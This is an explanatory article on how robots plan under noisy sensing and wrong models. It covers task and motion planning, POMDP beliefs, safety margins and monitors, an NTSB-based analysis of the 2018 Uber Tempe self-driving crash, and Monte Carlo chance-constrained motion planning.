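# How robots plan when their sensors are noisy and their models are wrong

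## How robots plan, and how errors in sensing and modelling enter

Robot planning means choosing a robot's actions and the movements that carry them out. A robot plans from an internal picture of its surroundings, which its software builds from sensor readings and stored models of objects, the robot's own body and what each action does. Some of that picture is always wrong. The example of a robot arm fetching a cup from a cluttered table shows how these errors arise and how they affect the arm's movements.

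### From camera image to movement

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a tray, and a box partly hides the cup from a camera beside the table. Perception software finds the objects in the camera image and measures their distance. A state estimator merges these detections with earlier ones and with readings from the arm's joints. Its output, the state estimate, lists each object's pose (position and orientation) relative to the robot's base.

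Task planning means choosing which actions to take and in what order. It uses a coarser description of the scene, made of predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the cup is on the table", written `on cup table` in *Unified Task and Motion Planning using Object-centric Abstractions of Motion Constraints* (2023). Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Picking up the cup requires an empty hand and an arm within reach of the cup. Afterwards, the cup is in the hand and no longer on the table. The task planner searches for a sequence of actions whose effects lead from the current predicates to the goal.

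Motion planning means finding a movement that the robot can execute without collision. The joint angles of a six-joint arm form one point q in a six-dimensional configuration space. Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, define a constraint F(q) that equals 1 where the arm touches nothing and 0 elsewhere. A motion plan is a continuous path from the present configuration to one that reaches the cup, with F equal to 1 at every point along it. To compute F, collision-checking software places a geometric model of the arm among the objects in the state estimate. The path is therefore collision-free on the estimated table, but the arm may still hit something on the real one if the estimate is wrong.

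Task planning and motion planning depend on each other. Garrett and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pour out the contents of a blue cup while a green block obstructs every grasp within reach. A task planner working alone would start with "pick up the blue cup", but no feasible motion does this. Task and motion planning (TAMP) solves both problems together, so that each chosen action has a feasible movement. Here it produces a longer plan that moves the block first. Shakey, an early mobile robot, could not look for another action sequence if the motions for the one it had chosen turned out to be impossible.

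A controller then turns the path into motor commands many times a second and corrects the joints when they stray, but it cannot correct the path itself. If the state estimate puts the cup 2 cm too far to the left, even a good controller will move the gripper 2 cm too far to the left.

When a grasp fails, the robot can look again and replan. In *Task and Motion Planning for Execution in the Real*, Pan, Shome and Kavraki (2024) ran forty real-robot trials of a system that does this. The system leaves gaps in the plan where information is missing, such as the pose of an object in a closed drawer, and fills them during execution with prepared behaviours that respond to sensor readings. If a behaviour fails, the failure becomes a constraint on the next plan, but only if the robot detects it.

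Basic TAMP methods don't account for these problems while planning. *A Survey of Optimization-based Task and Motion Planning* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual assumptions: each action has exactly one outcome, the planner has complete models and complete knowledge of the current state, and a plan is a fixed sequence without branches. Garrett and colleagues also assume rigid objects of known shape. Most of these assumptions can fail if someone has moved a cup or if the cup slips.

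### Learned policies

A learned policy replaces the chain with a neural network that maps observations directly to actions, without an explicit planner. One common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) writes the VLA policy as π(a<sub>t:t+H</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>, p<sub>t</sub>, g), a probability distribution over the next short sequence of actions given the current image o<sub>t</sub>, the arm's joint readings p<sub>t</sub> and the instruction g. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the actions in recorded demonstrations.

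Such a network need not contain anything an engineer could inspect as a list of objects, a collision constraint or a precondition. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *UniManip*, object that these policies often behave as black boxes, with few built-in ways to check progress through a long task. Calibration, the measured relation between camera and robot, also still matters. Demonstrations commonly record movements in coordinates fixed to the robot, while the images come from a camera in a particular position. According to *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), training rarely makes the relation between the two explicit, so if someone moves the camera, engineers may have no single number to re-measure.

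The designs overlap. *VLAMotor* (2026) distinguishes monolithic VLAs, in which one network does everything, from hierarchical ones, in which a planner splits the task into basic actions and a separate policy executes them.

### Noise and model error

Sensor noise is random error in measurements, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. Model error is systematic error in what the robot assumes about its body, the world or the effects of its actions, and averaging does not remove it.

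Suppose each camera frame gives the cup's position with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 2 cm. Averaging n frames divides this by √n, so 16 frames reduce it to 2/√16 = 0.5 cm. Suppose the calibration also places the camera 2 cm from where it is. All 16 frames share that error, so averaging does not reduce it. The typical total error is √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.06 cm, and 1,600 frames would only reduce it to 2.00 cm.

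Real depth cameras have both random noise and systematic offsets. In *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras*, Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues (2017) measured 2.1 mm of depth noise at a distance of 1 m on an older Intel model, and calibration offsets on the order of 5 mm. The offsets averaged out to zero across several cameras, but a robot with one camera has the same offset in every frame. Errors in different frames may also not be independent. Averaging more than 1,000 frames of a motionless scene still left a bumpy surface, because identical input images produce identical matching errors. Moving the camera's infrared projector during the averaging removed the bumps.

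Engineers can correct a fixed sensor error by comparing the sensor with a more accurate one. Zuñiga-Noël, Ruiz-Sarmiento and Gonzalez-Jimenez (2019), in *Intrinsic Calibration of Depth Cameras for Mobile Robots*, drove a robot towards and away from a wall, compared its depth cameras with a laser scanner, and fitted a correction for each pixel. This cut the error by up to 4 cm at 4 m. Without the correction, depth errors could make an open doorway appear so narrow that the robot's software treated driving through it as a collision.

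*RoboCulture* (2025) shows by derivation, for a laboratory robot, that a wrong camera position adds a constant offset, while a wrong camera angle adds an error that can grow in proportion to distance. An angle error of one degree produces a position error of about 1.7 cm at 1 m and 3.5 cm at 2 m. *AnchorHEC* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists remounted cameras, shifted fixed cameras and vibration as reasons to recalibrate.

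Model error does not average out, but it sometimes cancels. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation*, locate the target and the gripper in the same camera image and steer by the difference between their positions. An error in the camera's assumed position shifts both points equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it. An error in the camera's assumed angle still misdirects the correction, but the effect shrinks as the gripper nears the target. *Eye-in-Finger* (2025) tested visual feedback on a robot that handles LEGO bricks, using a deliberately wrong calibration. With a camera in the robot's finger, success stayed at 100% up to a calibration error of 2.0 mm, whereas without feedback it dropped sharply past 0.8 mm.

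### How the plan goes wrong

| Failure | With the cup |
| --- | --- |
| Missed object | The box hides a glass, and the arm's path runs through it. |
| Phantom object | The software takes a reflection for an obstacle, and the planner finds no way past it. |
| Wrong pose | The estimate is 2 cm off, and a finger lands on the rim. |
| Wrong predicate | The state estimate lists the cup as empty. It is full, and the arm tips it. |
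| Wrong action effect | The plan assumes that closing the gripper secures the cup, but the cup slips out. |
| Wrong dynamics | The cup is heavier than the model assumes, and the arm sags or overshoots. |
| Stale map | Someone has moved the cup since the last look. |
| Delay | Processing an image takes 0.2 s while someone slides the cup along at 30 cm/s, so the estimate lags by 6 cm. |

Some perception errors produce estimates that look normal. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) describes real-robot failures in which the object tracker drifted off a cube, lost another behind the closing gripper, and once locked onto a reflection in the table. All these errors passed the system's confidence check. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes how a robot can grasp a fish burger, classify it as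 a chicken burger and carry on, with each later step of the plan following correctly from a false predicate.

Errors in predicting an action's effects are a separate problem from errors in perception. *RoboARC* (2026) sets physical puzzles for AI agents that control a robot. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pushed a sheath straight onto a bundle of fibres with a firm grip, as planned, but the fibres bent around the rim. In another run of the same step, the plan was sound but the grip slipped. Perception still accounts for much of the shortfall. Giving Astra both object poses and part geometry raised its score from 24% to 60%, although poses alone added only 4 points and geometry alone 13.

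The causes of failure vary from system to system. In *FOCI Policy* (2026), a manipulation system that estimates each object's pose only once, wrong poses caused 54% of 26 failed trials, motion-planning failures 27% and unstable grasps 19%. This is a small sample from one laboratory, so the ranking may not hold for other systems. Longer tasks are more likely to fail because, as Liu and colleagues stress, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of success at each step. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time give about a 60% chance of finishing.

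Some delay comes from the hardware. LaValle and Hutchinson (1998) note in *An Objective-Based Framework for Motion Planning under Sensing and Control Uncertainties* that joint controllers typically run much faster than the vision system that supplies them, so the arm moves for many control cycles using an old image.

### Beliefs and the POMDP

A single best estimate discards the information about how doubtful it is. A belief keeps it: a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, which the robot updates as observations arrive. Write b(s) for the probability of state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives

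b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) · Σ<sub>s</sub> T(s, a, s′) b(s) / η

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and Z(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o in s′ after action a. The sum gives the probability of reaching s′ before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by Z gives more weight to states in which the observation is more likely, and η rescales the results so that they add up to one.

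Suppose there are two boxes on the table, with the cup behind one and a full wine glass behind the other, and the robot initially considers both arrangements equally likely. One look with the camera identifies the cup's side correctly 85% of the time. If the result is "left", the probability that the cup is on the left becomes 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second, independent look with the same result raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.97.

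To decide whether a second look is worth the time, the robot can assign 10 points to grasping the cup, −100 to knocking over the glass and −1 to each look. These numbers come from a standard exercise about a tiger behind one of two doors, which is the running example in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022). After one look, reaching left is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two looks that agree, it is worth about +6.7.

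The calculation assumes that the two looks are independent. If a single reflection fooled the camera both times, the second look adds no information, the true probability is still 0.85, and the reach that the calculation recommends isn't worth the risk. Bayes' rule accounts for the noise that Z describes, but it can't correct errors in Z itself.

The general form of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, defines it by six items, ⟨S, A, O, T, Z, R⟩: the possible states, actions and observations, the functions T and Z from above, and a reward R. The solution is a policy that assigns an action to every belief so as to maximise expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Such a policy takes the second look,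 without being explicitly programmed to, whenever the information is expected to increase total reward by more than looking reduces it.

Most robots cannot compute exact solutions. Finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. One difficulty is the number of states. If a table of 60 by 100 cm is divided into 1 cm squares, one cup has 6,000 possible positions and three objects have 216 billion combinations, and a belief needs a probability for each. The other difficulty is the number of possible futures. According to Lauri and colleagues, the number of conditional plans that an exact method must compare at t steps is, in the worst case, the number at t − 1 steps raised to the power of the number of observations, then multiplied by the number of actions. For the two boxes, with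 three actions and two observations, this gives 3, 27, 2,187 and more than 14 million plans for one to four steps, before the algorithm discards the useless ones.

Exact methods therefore suit problems with up to a few dozen states. Kurniawati describes a breakthrough solver that used a sample of representative beliefs to compute good policies, though they were not guaranteed to be optimal. It handled 870 states in about 50 hours, and its successors made the approach practical for a range of real robots.

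Keeping a belief does not guarantee better results. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) tested three planners in 1,350 simulated household episodes, giving them accurate, incomplete or outdated memory of where objects were. ReAct, in which a vision-language model picks one action at a time, completed 45% of the tasks, while Tru-POMDP, which maintains an explicit belief, completed 33%. Tru-POMDP stopped before acting in 18% of its episodes because the language model that proposes its hypotheses returned nothing usable. Its lower completion rate therefore probably reflects the implementation more than the principle of keeping a belief. However, ReAct's score for completion and efficiency fell from 0.71 with accurate memory to 0.52 with outdated memory.

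### Margins, monitors and fallbacks

Some error always remains, so engineers add a safety margin to keep the plan safe when the estimate is wrong. The margin can be extra distance or time, a lower speed, or a higher required probability of success. LaValle and Hutchinson set out two ways to size it. In a worst-case analysis, the planner assumes that errors stay within a fixed bound and looks for a plan that works for all of them, but for many tasks no such plan exists. In a probabilistic analysis, the planner accepts some chance of failure, and a chance constraint sets the maximum.

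Margins slow the robot and block some paths. If the gripper is 9 cm wide and the gap between the boxes is 12 cm, a margin of 1 cm on each side leaves a path, but a margin of 2 cm does not. With the larger margin, the planner finds no path to the cup, even though the real gap is wide enough. Halving the calibration error would open the path again, so better measurement is an alternative to slower or more roundabout motion.

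A runtime monitor watches the robot during operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback, such as stopping, slowing down or asking a person. For example, Hu and colleagues' two-armed system slows both arms when they come within 15 cm of each other and freezes them at 5 cm. It also caps the gripper's speed at 5 cm/s. If confidence in a detection stays below 0.6 for 15 consecutive control cycles, the working arm pauses while the other arm moves its camera to find a better view. Recovery took 1.8 seconds on average, and both arms halt if it hasn't succeeded after 10 seconds.

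The 15 cycles are there to avoid needless stops. A monitor that checks 20 times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand would stop the arm about once every 50 seconds. Waiting has its own price: 15 cycles last 0.75 s, in which a gripper at full speed covers almost 4 cm. (A separate check in the same system holds the arm still at once if confidence drops below 0.5.)

Stricter thresholds also throw away good data. Keselman and colleagues pointed Intel's camera at scenes too close for it to measure. Switching from no filtering to the strictest setting reduced false depth values from 91.3% of the data to 0.5%. It also reduced the range at which the camera could see nearly all of a white wall from 7.0 m to 4.2 m.

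Whether a fallback is safe depends on the robot and the situation. An arm that freezes above a table usually does no harm, but it may spill a full cup if it stops while holding the cup at an angle. A self-driving car that brakes hard may be hit from behind, and its designers have to weigh that risk against the chance that the obstacle ahead is real.

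## The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph (19.7 m/s) with a safety operator, an Uber employee, in the driver's seat. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 m away, but the car never braked for her.

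The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal liability, reconstructed the crash from data the car had recorded. The results are in its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and its *Vehicle Automation Report*, which has more detail on the software and is in the investigation's public docket.

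### From first detection to impact

The software combined readings from a lidar (a laser scanner), radars and cameras, and gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Most labels came with a goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history (its earlier positions). The motion planner steered or slowed only if that path met the car's own.

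| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Planner's response to her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
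| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to pass her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Can no longer pass; holds back braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which switched the software off, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. Some older accounts put the first detection at about 6 seconds before the impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds before. Those figures come from the NTSB's preliminary findings, which Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises.

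### Why the software predicted that a walking person would stand still

Working out an object's speed and direction takes at least two positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old label. That left one position and no velocity, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label stayed the same at the next update, the software again had a short history of positions to use, but it also assumed that an object labeled as a vehicle or bicycle would follow the lane. Neither prediction had the woman crossing the road, although at an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 m/s she would have moved almost 8 m sideways in those 5.6 seconds.

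Each change of label left the pedestrian's earlier recorded positions as accurate as before, and the car logged no sensor failure. The fault was in the software's model, which treated an object with a new label as a new object.

The software also assumed that objects labeled "other" had no goal, and it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The software could label an object as a pedestrian, but it could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that pedestrian's path by extending their measured movement, provided the label "pedestrian" persisted. The NTSB says the software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian because of this omission, but does not explain how a missing goal could affect a label. Uber had good reason to expect such crossings. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators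 told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and operator training covered jaywalking.

Unstable labels also occur outside Uber's system. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that 2.1% of the road users and objects tracked in a large dataset from the company Lyft changed their most likely label at least once. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of these cases and adds delay. The paper's method instead passes the probabilities of all labels to the path predictor, thus keeping a belief about what the object is. This improved predictions when labels were uncertain. However, the method depends on probabilities that reflect the real uncertainty, and Lyft's were nearly always close to 0 or 1, even for objects whose label changed.

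Another remedy is to treat every unknown object as a possible person. A Cruise robotaxi did this in San Francisco in October 2023, after a human driver had knocked a pedestrian into its lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the software stopped tracking her continuously 2 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It still ordered emergency braking for an unidentified obstacle, but only 0.25 seconds before impact. Braking half a second earlier, when she entered the lane, would have avoided hitting her.

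### The second without braking

Uber called the delay in the last rows of the table "action suppression". It applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as cases where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. The software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this second, but no alert sounded when it began.

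If the danger remained, the software calculated whether braking within those two limits could still prevent the collision, and braked if it could. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

Uber introduced the delay because it expected false alarms to cause needless hard braking. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking played a part. Although the delay guarded against needless braking, it left the car less time to avoid a collision.

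At 44 mph, the car covers about 20 m in one second. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes v²/2a = 19.7²/14, or about 28 m. The one-second delay raises this to about 47 m, so the software has to recognise the danger 2.4 seconds ahead instead of 1.4. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes also take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which raises the stopping distance to about 41 m even without the delay.

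In Tempe, the software detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds and about 22 m left, too late to stop within its limits. Removing only the delay would have alerted the operator a second earlier but made little other difference, because the rule against braking to soften an impact would still have applied. Without the delay or that rule, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph, by a rough calculation from the logged speeds. With the jerk limit still in place, the impact speed would have fallen only to about 35 mph.

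The software had already lost more time to wrong path predictions than it lost to the delay. The car covered about 85 m in the 4.4 seconds between first detection and the start of the delay.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where errors are normal. It objected to combining the delay with not braking for a collision that was already unavoidable. The length of the delay is also open to question. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that the best balance between speed and accuracy in a decision depends on the surroundings. A car on an empty country road may have time to confirm that a distant shape is a pedestrian, while an extra half-second in a busy city could be catastrophic. Uber's delay was always one second, in which a car travels 11 m at 25 mph and 20 m at 45 mph.

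### The disabled brakes and the inattentive operator

The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's software switched both off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit had no rule for conflicting commands.

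Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system reacted only 0.2 seconds before the point at which Uber's had recognised the emergency, but it braked at once. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

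With the factory system off, the main fallback was the operator. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

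Uber had weakened this fallback. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's. People are also poor at watching for rare failures, and they tend to watch automation less closely the better it works. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

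The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their overreliance on automation, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The finding covers the software's flaws as part of Uber's failure to manage known risks. According to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with the pedestrian's family.

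### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. It had made these changes:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes.
- It can predict that a pedestrian will cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer delays emergency braking, and it brakes even if that can only soften the impact.
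- The jerk limit is 20 m/s³, so the brakes reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stay on, with Uber's radars moved to another frequency.
- Two people ride in each car, and a camera system sounds a chime if the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. This version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of about 88 m, and predicted that she would cross. It started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. This is good evidence that the sensor data contained enough information to avoid her. However, Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers already knew. The new version also contained other changes, so the result cannot show how much each change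 contributed.

The crash log is strong evidence of how labelling errors led to this collision, because it records every label and plan. But it doesn't show how often labels changed harmlessly on the other 50,000 or so trips, or how many needless emergency stops the one-second delay prevented. Without those figures, nobody can tell from this crash whether the delay made Uber's cars more dangerous overall.

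Uber reported that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay, but that result covered only driving at up to 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m from 25 mph, a third of the distance it needs from 44 mph. At the lower speed, the software can therefore wait until an object is much closer, and easier to identify, before braking.

For ordinary cars, the trade-off at higher speeds is still in dispute. A US rule requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles by September 2029. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration amended the rule slightly in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Carmakers including Honda, Nissan and Volkswagen object that the test speeds are too high and will lead to more false braking, according to Automotive News' *New AEB rule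 will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024). The Department of Transportation's original proposal also included false-alarm tests, one of which uses a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In March 2026 the department said it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

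## Widening obstacles to meet a chosen collision probability

Uber's planner responded to the pedestrian only when a single predicted path for her crossed the car's. A planner can instead estimate how large its errors may be and set its distance from obstacles accordingly. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) describe such a method in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*. The method widens every obstacle on the robot's map, plans a path around them and simulates the robot following that path under random disturbances. It then adjusts the widening until the estimated probability of a collision matches a limit chosen in advance. The researchers tested the method only in simulation.

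### Clearance from one obstacle

Suppose a robot drives alongside a wall. Its sideways error has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the planned line, with a standard deviation σ of 5 cm. If the plan leaves a clearance d between the robot's side and the wall, the robot touches the wall whenever its error in that direction exceeds d. The probability of this is 1 − Φ(d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian error stays below z standard deviations. To keep it at a limit α, the planner needs

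d = zσ, with Φ(z) = 1 − α

For a limit of 1%, z is 2.33 and the clearance is 11.6 cm. The clearance rises to 15.5 cm for a limit of 0.1% and 18.6 cm for 0.01%, so each tenfold cut in risk adds only 3 or 4 cm. Widening obstacles this way is the simplest form of a chance constraint.

### From one point to a whole path

A robot can hit something anywhere along its path, and planners usually check the risk at a series of waypoints. The probability of at least one collision at these waypoints is no greater than the sum of the probabilities at each one, a result called the union bound or Boole's inequality. With 100 waypoints and a total limit of 1%, the planner can allow 0.01% at each, which raises the clearance from 11.6 to 18.6 cm.

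The bound holds however the errors at different waypoints are related, but how much it overstates the risk depends on that relation. If the errors were independent, the true total would be almost exactly 1%. In practice, a robot that is 10 cm too far left at one waypoint is still about 10 cm too far left a moment later. In the extreme case, the error stays the same along the whole wall, so the robot touches the wall either at every waypoint or at none. The true total is then 0.01%, a hundredth of the limit, and a margin of 11.6 cm would have been enough to meet the limit.

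Adding waypoints makes this worse. At a clearance of 11.6 cm, the sum is 100% over 100 waypoints and a meaningless 1,000% over 1,000. Some planners instead use the formula 1 − ∏(1 − p<sub>i</sub>), where p<sub>i</sub> is the collision probability at waypoint i. This formula treats the waypoints as independent and gives 63% for 100 of them and more than 99.99% for 1,000. Janson and colleagues prove that, on any fixed path in their setting, the sum grows without limit and the product formula approaches 100% as waypoints are added. This happens because Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so every point on the path has some chance of a collision. A planner using either formula would therefore reject every path if it spaced its waypoints closely enough.

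Checking only widely spaced waypoints can understate the risk, because the corner of an obstacle may stick out between two of them. A better approximation calculates the risk at each waypoint given that the robot has not collided so far. It cuts off the part of the distribution that lies inside an obstacle and approximates the rest with a new Gaussian. The resulting estimate is usually much closer to the true risk, but it can be too high or too low.

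### The planning problem

Janson and colleagues therefore put the limit on the whole path. They model the robot by two equations:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = Ax<sub>t</sub> + Bu<sub>t</sub> + v<sub>t</sub>  
y<sub>t</sub> = Cx<sub>t</sub> + w<sub>t</sub>

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the robot's state (such as its position and velocity) at step t, u<sub>t</sub> is the command and y<sub>t</sub> is the measurement. The matrices A, B and C describe the robot and its sensors. The disturbance v<sub>t</sub> and the sensor noise w<sub>t</sub> are Gaussian with zero mean and known covariances (the spread in each direction and how the directions vary together).

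A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller keeps the robot near the planned path. Its Kalman filter combines the model's prediction with each new measurement to estimate how far the robot has strayed. The controller then multiplies this estimate by a gain matrix L<sub>t</sub> and adds the result to the planned command. The gains minimise the expected sum of squared deviations and squared corrections, weighted as the engineer chooses.

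The planner has to find the planned commands that

- minimise the cost of the path, such as its length,
- subject to P(the robot's actual path touches an obstacle) ≤ α,
- with the LQG controller correcting deviations, a Gaussian error in the starting position, and a planned path that ends in the goal region.

Including the controller matters because corrections stop errors from accumulating. If random disturbances push a robot sideways by a typical 1 cm per step and nothing corrects them, its typical error after 100 steps is √100 × 1 = 10 cm. If the controller removes half of the deviation at every step, the typical error levels off at about 1.2 cm.

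This problem is much easier than a full POMDP, whose solution assigns an action to every belief. The planner optimises one path and fixes in advance how the robot will respond to deviations. It cannot plan to take another observation and then choose between two routes based on it. The paper justifies this limitation on the grounds that robots commonly replan every few seconds anyway, by which time the map may have changed.

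### Plan, simulate, adjust

The algorithm searches for the right amount of widening by bisection, which halves the range of candidates at every round:

1. It widens all obstacles by the midpoint of the current range. If the range runs from 0 to 100 cm, it starts with 50 cm.
2. A deterministic planner, which ignores uncertainty, finds a low-cost path around the widened obstacles. The paper uses FMT* (Fast Marching Tree), which builds a tree of paths through a fixed set of sampled points.
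3. The algorithm simulates the LQG controller following this path under random noise, and estimates how often the robot would hit the obstacles at their real size.
4. If the estimate exceeds α, the algorithm discards the lower half of the range, and otherwise the upper half. If step 2 found no path, it counts the risk as zero, so that the next round tries narrower obstacles.

Seven rounds narrow a range of 100 cm to less than 1 cm. Widening the obstacles only produces more or less cautious paths for the simulation to test, so it guarantees nothing by itself. Any deterministic planner could replace FMT*.

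Bisection can get stuck when extra widening closes a gap and the path jumps to another route. In one test with a 1% target, the collision probability fell from 1.5% to 0.3% at such a jump, and no amount of widening gave 1%. The proposed remedy is to block the riskier route with an artificial obstacle and restart the search from the lower end of the range. The planner can then cut closer to the obstacles on the safer route until the risk reaches 1%.

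### Simulating rare collisions

Estimating a collision probability by counting collisions in ordinary simulations is slow when collisions are rare. With m simulations and a true probability p, the estimate's standard error is about 1/√(mp) as a fraction of p. Reducing that fraction to a tenth takes about 10,000 simulations if p is 1%, and a million if p is 0.01%. The planner would have to repeat this for every candidate path.

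Importance sampling makes collisions common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. For each nearby obstacle point, the method finds the most likely series of disturbances that would carry the robot there. It centres the simulated noise on that series rather than on zero, and it samples more often from the collisions that a quick approximation rates as more likely. A run that collides then counts as less than a whole collision if the altered noise made it more likely:

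p̂ = (1/m) Σ f(X<sub>i</sub>) P(X<sub>i</sub>) / Q(X<sub>i</sub>)

Here f(X<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if run X<sub>i</sub> collides and 0 otherwise. P is the probability density of the run under the real noise, and Q is its density under the altered noise.

In the wall example, the clearance is 11.6 cm. If the simulation centres the errors on 11.6 cm, half of the runs hit the wall. A run that only just touches the wall counts as 0.067 of a collision, and a run that goes deeper counts as less, so the average over all runs is still 1%. The standard error falls to a tenth of the true collision probability after about 270 runs instead of 9,900.

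The paper adds a second technique, control variates, which uses a quantity with a known average to correct for chance. The method replaces the nearby obstacles with flat boundaries, counts how often the simulated runs cross them, and compares that count with the expected count, which a formula gives. If a batch of runs crosses the boundaries more often than expected, it probably also contains too many collisions, so the method lowers its estimate of the collision probability. Crossings and collisions had a correlation of about 0.8 in the paper's tests. On their own, control variates would therefore reduce the variance of the estimate to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of its former value.

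### Accuracy and running time

Janson and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots in two and three dimensions. Some were single integrators, whose commands set the velocity, and others were double integrators, whose commands set the acceleration. Each result is an average over 400 planning runs with a collision probability limit of 1%. The table shows the collision probabilities that the older approximations would have given for the paths the algorithm chose.

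| Collision probability | Single integrator, 2D | Double integrator, 3D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo estimate | 1.01% | 0.66% |
| Sum over waypoints | 22.67% | 12.26% |
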